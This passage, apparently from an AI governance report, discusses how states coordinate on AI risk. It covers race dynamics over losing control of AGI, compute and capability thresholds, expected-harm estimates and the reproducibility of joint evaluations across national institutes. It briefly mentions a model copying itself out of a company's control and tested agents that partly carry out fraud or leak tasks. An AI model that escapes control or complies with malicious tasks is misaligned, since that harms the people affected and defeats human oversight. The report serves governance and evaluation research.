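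Players who did not know the threshold proposed more than players who knew it, but gave about half as much. Around four in five gave less than they had pledged, compared with one in fifty of those who knew the threshold. More than a third gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply, although the theory predicted that they would give nothing, so they were not purely selfish. Anyone judging an agreement by its stated ambition would have expected the wrong groups to succeed.

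### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Suppose the others give enough to reach the top of the uncertain range. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price minus the €0.05 it would have earned, but accepts a slightly higher risk of losing €15. The wider the range, the smaller the added risk. The gain and the added risk balance when the range is 15/0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

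The results, from 500 students, were close to this prediction. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups gave enough to be certain of avoiding catastrophe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was between 140 and 160, no group avoided it. The share of players who gave at least what they had pledged was 98% with a known threshold, 80% with a range of 145 to 155, 55% with 140 to 160, and 18% with 100 to 200. The reported results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of the 2012 study, so the two studies probably share 200 players and are not fully independent.

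The calculation also implies that cooperation can remain stable under more uncertainty when players have more to lose. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could be stable across the whole range from 100 to 200. Neither experiment tested this.

Players in these games knew the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also studied groups that did not know them. Their 300 students played in groups of six over ten rounds, and every group reached the threshold when players knew it was €120. Players generally contributed less when the threshold could be anywhere from €0 to €240, and contributions were especially low and erratic when players did not know how likely each value was. Groups did better if their members showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

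Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, used a similar ten-round game with 240 people from an Australian university to test whether a warning during play could restore cooperation. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold, which until then could have been anywhere from $0 to $240, was within 30% or within 10% of $120. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90% when the threshold was known, 42% when it was uncertain and groups got no warning, 38% after the vaguer warning, and 61% after the more precise one.

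The precise warning clearly raised contributions, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. These groups would have been completely safe if every player had given $22, but most settled for about $20 each, which left them with roughly even odds of staying safe.

In a later experiment, players also learned from the warning that the danger was closer than they had thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, recruited 750 people online, who played in groups of five with 40 tokens each. All groups reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64% reached a known threshold of 150, which required three-quarters of their tokens. So even certainty may not be enough when safety requires a large contribution. Of the groups that first expected a threshold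 of around 100 and then learned that it was around 150, 28% reached 150 after a vague warning and 36% after a precise one. Groups that faced an uncertain threshold centred on 150 from the start did about as well, at 28%.

These experiments are weak evidence about governments. All the players played for small sums, and all but those in the online study came from universities. They had equal resources, and each was accountable only to themselves, while a government has to satisfy voters, companies and armed forces. They also had no reason to want to beat one another, a difference that matters most for AI because states may value being ahead of a rival for its own sake.

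### Rivalry and the fear of losing control

One possible danger threshold in AI is the level of ability at which people can no longer control a system. Nobody knows where that level is, or whether developers will reach it. The experiments suggest that this uncertainty alone could give states an incentive to free-ride on each other's restraint.

Rivalry might lead officials to knowingly accept great danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and disputes an argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to this argument, a state should race whatever its rival does, because racing gains it a lead if the rival holds back and keeps it from falling behind if the rival races. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who reason this way could tolerate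 a chance of more than 10% of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Companies have similar incentives. A developer pays for its own safety measures, while everyone benefits, including competitors that spend nothing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that both companies and countries may therefore invest too little in safety.

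A race to artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may be a coordination problem because losing control of it would harm the winner too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race makes strategic sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but a system that powerful is also the kind most likely to cause a war or escape control. In the paper's example, a state sees a 10% chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. Both states would then rather hold back together than race, and each would race only if it expected the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise suggests in its subtitle that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

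The free-rider table above can show how this works. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing control whenever at least one state goes ahead, and that both states value this outcome at −10. Going ahead alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 from holding back together:

| | The other state holds back | The other state goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Your state holds back | 3 | −1 |
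| Your state goes ahead | 2.6 | −0.1 |

This is a difficult coordination problem. Your state should hold back only if it is at least 69% sure that the other state will too. If the chance of losing control is 5% instead of 10%, going ahead alone is worth 3.3 and the free-rider problem returns.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely and how bad a loss of control would be, and whether governments on both sides believe it. If one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 1%, they face different problems even while discussing the same treaty. A government may also think that its own developers are more careful than its rival's, in which case fear of an accident becomes a reason to reach AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this kind of reasoning on other grounds, mainly that racing increases various risks, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and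 that one state's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too.

People who consider a loss of control catastrophic can also cite the theory behind the experiments, in which a large enough loss keeps cooperation stable despite wide uncertainty. But that result requires a known upper limit on how much restraint is needed, an amount everyone agrees would be safe. AI has no such agreed limit, and estimates of the odds are also disputed.

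Neither side has settled the matter, because the numbers in such tables are assumptions. *Against racing to AGI* warns against reading much into its figures beyond their order. For a limit on the most capable systems, negotiators would be wise to plan for a free-rider problem. If they wrongly assume a coordination problem, they may sign an agreement without penalties that each side has reason to break. The opposite mistake would give them more enforcement than they need, although demanding it could delay an agreement.

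### The developer that does least

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. If that lag holds, an ability that first appears in a company's private model will be available a few months later to anyone with suitable hardware. The estimate is for models in general, so the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter.

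Keeping a dangerous ability out of public hands is therefore a weakest-link problem. If nine of ten capable developers keep their weights private and the tenth publishes, the ability is public. An agreement that binds only the leading companies delays public access by about four months but does not prevent it. The delay is valuable if governments and companies use it to prepare, for instance by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find.

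The comparison with smallpox is imperfect. Most countries that struggled to eliminate the disease wanted it gone but needed help. An open-weight developer can decline to publish without help, but it may lose users and influence. Its government is in much the same position as the last country in Barrett's model, because it would bear only part of the worldwide harm from publication. If other developers hold back, publishing may become more attractive, since the only company offering a powerful open model has no direct competitors. Offering help worked for smallpox, but here it would not be enough unless it also made up for what the developer and its government would lose.

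The lag matters less for the risk that a developer loses control of a new system. That would probably happen first at one of the few frontier companies, so safety would depend most on the least careful of them. Open-weight developers would start to matter as they reached similar capabilities.

### Different targets, different incentives

Whether states' interests line up also depends on what they are trying to agree on. Agreeing on a common way of testing models is mostly a coordination problem. A test result is more useful to a country if others accept it, so each country that adopts the method makes it more attractive to the rest. Barrett and Dannenberg describe the same effect in technology standards and credit it with helping a treaty limit oil releases from tankers. States may still disagree about whose method to adopt, but once most have chosen one, few will gain by leaving it.

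AI safety research is closer to a free-rider problem, because published results help countries that paid nothing for them. But a great power may have so much to lose that it funds the research whatever others do. Economists call states in this position a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest the term may apply to the leading AI powers. They also note that some safety research makes AI more capable, which gives a state a reason to keep the results to itself.

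The dispute over whether states are driven more by rivalry or by shared fear matters most for limits on the most capable systems. The success of restrictions on publishing weights depends on the least cooperative developer. An agreement that combines several of these aims could fail over the hardest one, even if every state accepts the rest. Negotiators might therefore agree on testing methods in a separate, earlier agreement.

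States can also change the incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the ozone treaty, which restricted trade with countries outside it. If a state loses more from such restrictions than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to join. The free-rider problem then becomes a coordination problem.

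## Choosing what to target in AI

Governments that want an agreement on AI have to decide what it should limit or require. The smallpox campaign's move from counting vaccinations to counting cases suggests four tests for a target:

1. It can be observed. Outsiders can find out the true value without relying on the word of the company or government concerned.
2. It tracks the harm. Getting closer to the target makes the harm less likely or less severe.
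3. States can act on it. Governments have some means of changing the result, such as a law or a budget.
4. It keeps its meaning. The same number stands for the same danger ten years later.

The target of zero smallpox cases passed all four tests. For instance, each case was itself the harm, and a case in 1977 was as bad as one in 1959. No candidate target in AI does as well.

### Training compute

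Compute is the easiest candidate to observe, because training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips and developers plan the training well ahead. The European Union and California have both written compute thresholds into law.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classifies it as posing systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to, and must assess and reduce the model's risks (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).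 The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers of the largest models must produce safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting,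 according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the 10²⁵ figure. The amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In November 2026, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

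The main weakness of a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C/gⁿ operations in n years. Published estimates of g run from 3 to 60, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*. The table shows what this means for a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, with a sixfold rate added as an illustration:

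| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed three years later | Time until the need falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 months |

After three years, the lowest and highest estimates of progress differ by a factor of 8,000, so nobody can predict when a threshold will need lowering. Even at the slowest rate, the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's equals only about two years of progress.

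A fixed compute threshold covers leading developers' newest models as long as those developers keep using more compute, but it misses smaller models that later match them in capability. California's legislature wrote in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

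According to *Beyond Training* (2026), all existing compute thresholds also leave out inference, the computation used to run a model after training. The paper reports that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design may take only 10²⁴ in another that reasons for longer or generates many answers and combines them. Developers can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

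Hooker's objection is convincing if compute is the target itself. It is less convincing if governments use compute only to decide which models to examine first, which is close to what the EU does by letting providers contest the presumption. Flagging a harmless model then leads only to an unnecessary assessment. Regulators still need another way to find small but dangerous models.

### Capability thresholds

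A threshold based on what a model can do is more directly related to the harm, and the leading companies already have such thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The table paraphrases Anthropic's policy as of February 2026 (for cyber attacks) and April 2026 (for the rest), Google DeepMind's as of September 2025 and OpenAI's as of April 2025.

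| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | No threshold | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
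| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain and use weapons that could be catastrophic. Upper: it significantly helps threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, towards damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | It helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | High: it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
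| Automated AI research | AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | The model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm the model would add, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model can cross one without crossing the other. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that cyber capabilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear, and it dropped the cyber category in the February 2026 version.

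Two models released in April 2026 show why the choice of target matters. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

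The companies' wording is most similar for the lower biological threshold, but similar wording is weak evidence of agreement. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that "many models already" provide significant help if its upper threshold is read literally. It did not think this reading captured the risk it was concerned about, and said it would probably revise the text. If a treaty used such language, each party could choose between the literal meaning and the intended one.

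For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues suggest a common minimum that does not rely on this kind of wording. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model's rate of completing the simulated attack was distinguishable from zero. The number of attempts, the software around the model and its limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes) would all be fixed in advance. Models complete more of the attack when they can use more tokens, so a model that fails at 100 million might succeed with a higher limit.

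To reduce the influence of luck, they would calculate a confidence interval for the true completion rate and apply the threshold when its lower end is above zero. This achieves little, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would still have about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and falling below the threshold. More attempts would help, as long as every company had to make the same number.

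A capability threshold keeps its meaning better than a compute threshold, because efficiency gains do not change what it means to complete an attack. However, capability tests become less useful as models improve. Leading models already score about 93% on Cybench, an older cyber benchmark, so it can hardly distinguish between them. The danger of a given ability also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims defend themselves, and a test of the model cannot measure either.

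### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues try to include these circumstances by translating the companies' thresholds into a common unit, expected harm. For each type of attack, they use the formula

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One proposal defines AI's contribution as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack. This total is multiplied by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, 2 if the weights are public, and close to 0 if only the developer's staff have access.

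One of their calculations concerns ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Without AI, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in all. They then assume that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts, of which 60% would succeed:

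5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Adding nine other types of attack brings the annual total to $67.9 billion. By comparison, California's law treats $1 billion of damage from a single incident as catastrophic.

Few of the inputs are measurements. The harm from all ten types of attack without AI totals $500 billion, which matches a published estimate of global cybercrime damage with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate comes from Mythos Preview completing six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues chose the other main inputs themselves, including the number of attempts, the baseline success rates, the harm per success, the extra attempts due to AI and the multipliers for release. They call these inputs illustrative and say that nobody should base release decisions on them without independent validation.

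The result is very sensitive to such choices. Multiplying the chances of success for each phase of an attack instead gives an overall chance of 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. But the calculation counts only extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders.

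Even with better data, the total would be a poor target for frontier AI. Almost three-quarters of it comes from phishing and other fairly simple attacks. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to models much weaker than Mythos Preview. The total would also rise only modestly as models became able to carry out sophisticated attacks. Anterola and colleagues do not base their proposed cyber threshold on these dollar figures.

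For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any figure. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of success is 50% at planning, 1% at preparation and 100% at every other stage. Perfect advice on planning would only raise the overall chance from 0.5% to 1%, while raising the chance at preparation to 10% would make it 5%. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, and there are no agreed tests for preparation or delivery.

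There are also almost no past attacks from which to estimate the numbers. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reported no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans made by teams with a language model and plans made by teams with only the internet. In later trials by Anthropic, its models raised participants' scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and then 1.97, but a newer model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the results came without confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues suggest a future threshold at which experts' estimates imply, say, a doubling of the chance of success, mainly through help with the physical stages, but these estimates do not exist yet.

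### The rate of AI progress

AI that automates AI research could bring every other danger sooner, but there is no past record for estimating the harm. For this risk, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a model crosses if it speeds up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

Anterola and colleagues derive the figure from the companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which would produce twelve extra months of progress over a year. OpenAI's is a fivefold increase for "several months", which Anterola and colleagues interpret as three. Each month at that rate produces four extra months of progress, so three months also produce twelve. Google DeepMind gives no figure, so its wording is compatible with either threshold.

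One measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Two older Anthropic models give a baseline of 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. This exceeded the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, but only over four and a half months, and the scores do not show whether automation was the cause.

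This candidate is easy to calculate from published scores, and its baseline comes from a fixed period, so a gradual acceleration cannot go undetected by raising the baseline. But a new model's score shows how fast progress was before that model could contribute to research. A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold. The rate has a more basic defect as a sign of danger, because models could become extremely dangerous without ever crossing the threshold if scores kept rising by 16 points a year.

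### Required safeguards

A target could instead specify how well companies must protect their models. Governments can act on this directly, for example by requiring identity checks for users or better protection of model weights. But it is hard to decide how much protection is enough.

To calculate how much harmful use safeguards can allow, Anterola and colleagues divide the harm a government is willing to accept by the harm expected from public access. For a model like Mythos Preview, that is $1 billion divided by $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to reduce harmful use to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use the model. The percentage depends on all the doubtful assumptions behind the $67.9 billion, but the method shows what an auditor would have to measure.

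As a hypothetical example, suppose identity checks let through 2% of malicious users and monitoring misses half of what those users do. Exposure is then 1% of the public level. If stolen accounts and leaks raise it to 2%, the company misses the target even though its identity checks look strict. Outsiders can learn these figures only if the company lets them test its defences and examine its records.

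The requirement must also become stricter as models improve. If the harm expected from public access doubles, the permitted exposure halves. Safeguards on the developer's servers cannot protect a model once its weights are public, so for open-weight models the target has to apply before release.

### A count of serious incidents

Counting serious incidents comes closest to counting smallpox cases or road deaths, since it measures the harm itself. "Serious" could be defined using the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

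Many AI harms are harder to classify than a case of smallpox. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives three examples: a cyber attack that disrupts safety procedures in a biological laboratory, psychological harm that develops gradually among vulnerable users, and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but does nothing further. Somebody would have to decide whether each is an AI incident and how serious it is. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides nuclear regulators with a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, but no vocabulary for AI incidents is as well established.

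Reporting would also be incomplete. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, a small fraction of the estimated $500 billion in damage worldwide. Most of the gap may exist because the two figures cover different geographical areas. A government or company that wanted to look successful could lower its count by investigating less.

Governments learn very little from counting rare catastrophes until it is too late. The number of sophisticated biological attacks is already effectively zero, so a target of zero would be met from the start. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, a decade would pass without one about a third of the time. Counting is more useful for smaller, frequent incidents such as fraud, because governments can see whether the numbers are rising or falling.

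### Prohibitions and red lines

A prohibition, often called a red line, sets the target at zero for some activity or type of system. Its supporters can argue that governments then do not have to agree on a finer measure, such as how many dollars of expected harm are acceptable. Anterola and colleagues argue similarly that their cyber threshold, which separates no successful attacks from some, is easier to defend than a particular success rate, such as 5%.

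A red line also gives governments a definite limit when they do not know where the danger begins. States may still be tempted to go slightly past it, but everyone can recognise and respond to a breach, which is harder when a state has only promised to be careful.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a ban on the most dangerous models would have to apply to training. A developer may need tens of thousands of chips to train a model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The regime he describes would therefore ban training above a compute limit but allow people to keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. He wants governments to keep this option open even if they do not think a ban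 is justified today.

Somebody still has to define where the red line is. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or do either after modification. Because nobody can test a model for this before it exists, his regime uses compute as the boundary. As with any compute threshold, governments would have to keep lowering it as efficiency improved. Barnett thinks they would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

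Setting the limit very low would give governments more time before they had to change it. It would also prohibit many harmless models, so companies and their governments would have more reason to resist.

Defining the harmful result instead of the model only partly avoids the problem. From 2 December 2026, the EU prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Almost everyone can agree on what this forbids. But according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, providers may sell a system capable of producing such material if it has "adequate technical safeguards", so regulators and courts still have to decide what is adequate. A ban on helping people build biological weapons would raise the same question, since models that could help also have legitimate uses in medicine.

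### The candidates compared

Governments could combine several measures, using compute to select models for testing, capability thresholds to decide which of those models need safeguards, and incident counts to check whether the safeguards work. A small set of capability thresholds with fixed tests is the most promising basis for a shared target, because the alternatives either lose their meaning quickly or depend on quantities that nobody can yet measure. Cyber attacks are the best place to start, since a usable test already exists.

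| Candidate | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it track the harm? | Can states act on it? | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly, because large training runs need many chips | Loosely | Yes, as the EU and California do | No, because efficiency improves |
| Capability thresholds | Yes, with access to the model and a fixed test | Fairly well, but harm also depends on release and defences | Yes, by requiring safeguards | Partly, because tests wear out |
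| Expected harm | No, they can only estimate it | Yes, if the estimates are right | Indirectly, through rules on release | Yes in principle, but the inputs need constant updating |
| Rate of AI progress | Yes, but only after models come out | Weakly, because steady progress can also be dangerous | Only by slowing development or requiring safeguards | Partly, because the benchmarks change |
| Required safeguards | Only with access to the company | Yes, if auditors test them realistically | Yes, until the weights are public | No, because better models need stronger safeguards |
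| Serious incidents | Yes for large and sudden ones, poorly for others | Yes, but only after the harm | Indirectly | Yes, once states agree on a definition |
| Prohibition | Depends on the boundary | Yes, if the boundary is in the right place | Yes, but a broad ban is costly | Only if the boundary does, which a compute limit does not |

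## Getting the same reading in different countries

A fixed test can define a capability threshold for several countries only if their laboratories get the same result for the same model. Otherwise each government can rely on its own laboratory's figure, and the governments will argue about the measurement instead of the model.

### What a measure needs

Suppose several countries along a river agree that its water may contain at most 10 micrograms of lead per litre. Before they can rely on one another's readings, they need four things:

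1. A written protocol. This fixes where staff collect the water, how they treat it and how they calculate the result.
2. A reference material. Each laboratory regularly tests a sample whose lead content it already knows. A wrong reading reveals a problem with its equipment or method.
3. A known error. Repeated measurements of the same sample vary a little, and the laboratory has to report by how much. A reading of 9 micrograms is good evidence of compliance if the error is 0.3, but not if it is 3.
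4. Agreement between laboratories. All of them test portions of the same sample and compare results. One laboratory might get about 9 every time and another about 11, and neither could discover this by repeating its own test.

An AI test needs a longer protocol than a water test. The protocol has to specify the questions, the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of tokens it may process, and its temperature, which controls how random its output is. Every laboratory can run an identical copy of an open-weight model, so such a model can serve as the reference material, as a Dutch laboratory's reference vaccine did in the smallpox campaign.

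According to NIST, the American measurement agency, consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge" in early 2026.

### Three joint tests

The network of ten government testing institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain took over as coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has published three joint testing exercises, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

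| | Pilot (November 2024) | Language exercise (February 2025) | Agent exercise (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for hacking |
| Languages | English, and 14 languages in one of the tests | Ten | Nine for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | Requests involving crime, privacy or intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking puzzles |
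| Who ran the main tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for hacking |

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the pilot that came closest to having several teams run an identical test. All three teams gave the model the same school mathematics problems, showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples, yet the American team measured an accuracy of 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

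The teams shared their code and logs and traced the difference to the limit on the model's output length and the way each team's software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

Some disagreement remained even then. Britain reported 94.8%, plus or minus 0.6 points, and the United States 96.4%, plus or minus 0.5, so the two ranges did not overlap. Each team's stated error was probably too small, because it left out differences between laboratories.

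On reading comprehension, the teams deliberately wrote their own instructions. The British team measured a score of 73.3 out of 100, Singapore's team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, so the test partly measured the tester's effort. Under a treaty, a government that wanted a low reading for a model could get one by putting little effort into the test.

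### When the scorer is another model

Grading a reply to a question about money laundering takes judgement, whereas a mathematics answer can be marked right or wrong. In the language exercise, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the models, and a third model judged the replies, followed by native speakers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge model and the native speakers disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In four of the ten languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%.

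The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The judge model often accepted such replies because of the warning. On average, people found 85.1% of one tested model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. This 11.4-point gap was smaller than the share of Japanese replies on which the judge model and the people disagreed.

Some disagreements came from differences in national law. One prompt was meant to test whether models respect the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute, which assessed the Cantonese replies, pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The countries have to agree on which law the test should assume, because better software cannot resolve such cases.

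The judge models did worse in the agent exercise. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, testing whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. One judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. In one case, an agent began a malicious task, then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judge models counted it as a pass.

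People also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Each model attempted the 156 tasks only once per language. The better model passed 46% of them on average across the nine languages, and at that rate chance alone can move the result for one language by about 8 points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little.

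### Which settings matter

The hacking tests in the agent exercise provide better evidence on how much a protocol must specify. British, European and Australian testers gave two models the same puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes had little effect. Changing the agents' instructions made no significant difference. Neither did removing one of their tools, because they found simple ways to work without it. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, although newer models complete more of the simulated network attack when they can use more tokens.

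When testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the other model's score hardly changed. Other settings probably limited how random the second model's output could become. A protocol that fixes only the temperature can therefore treat two models differently.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. With the standard instructions, the stronger model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts at Intercode puzzles but only about 11% of its attempts at the harder Cybench puzzles. The parties therefore have to specify which puzzles they mean for "good at hacking" to have a fixed meaning.

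The models also had to attempt each puzzle several times because their results varied. The stronger model solved 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the weaker model was inconsistent on 45. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts, but ten attempts were hardly better than five.

These exercises included few real comparisons between laboratories. Singapore ran the main tests of language, fraud and leaks, while most other institutes translated tasks and judged replies. Japan and Australia repeated the language tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. Kenya, the network's only African member, designed ten of the fraud tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run a model in any of the exercises. The United States is not listed as a participant in the language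 or agent exercises. China is not in the network, so Chinese and American testers have not compared results in this way.

### What the institutes have agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of this experience into a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends a written protocol that covers which questions to include, how to put them to the model and how to score the output. When testers compare models, they should always use the same scoring criteria. They should also check automatic scoring against human judgement on a representative sample.

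The guide is less strict about how testers get the output. To find the most a model can do, testers may need different instructions for different models, because instructions that suit one may hide what another can do. That is sound advice for research, but in a treaty it would allow the differences that appeared in the pilot's reading test. Negotiators could count the highest result from any approved laboratory, provided that another laboratory can reproduce it, so that a government would gain nothing by testing carelessly.

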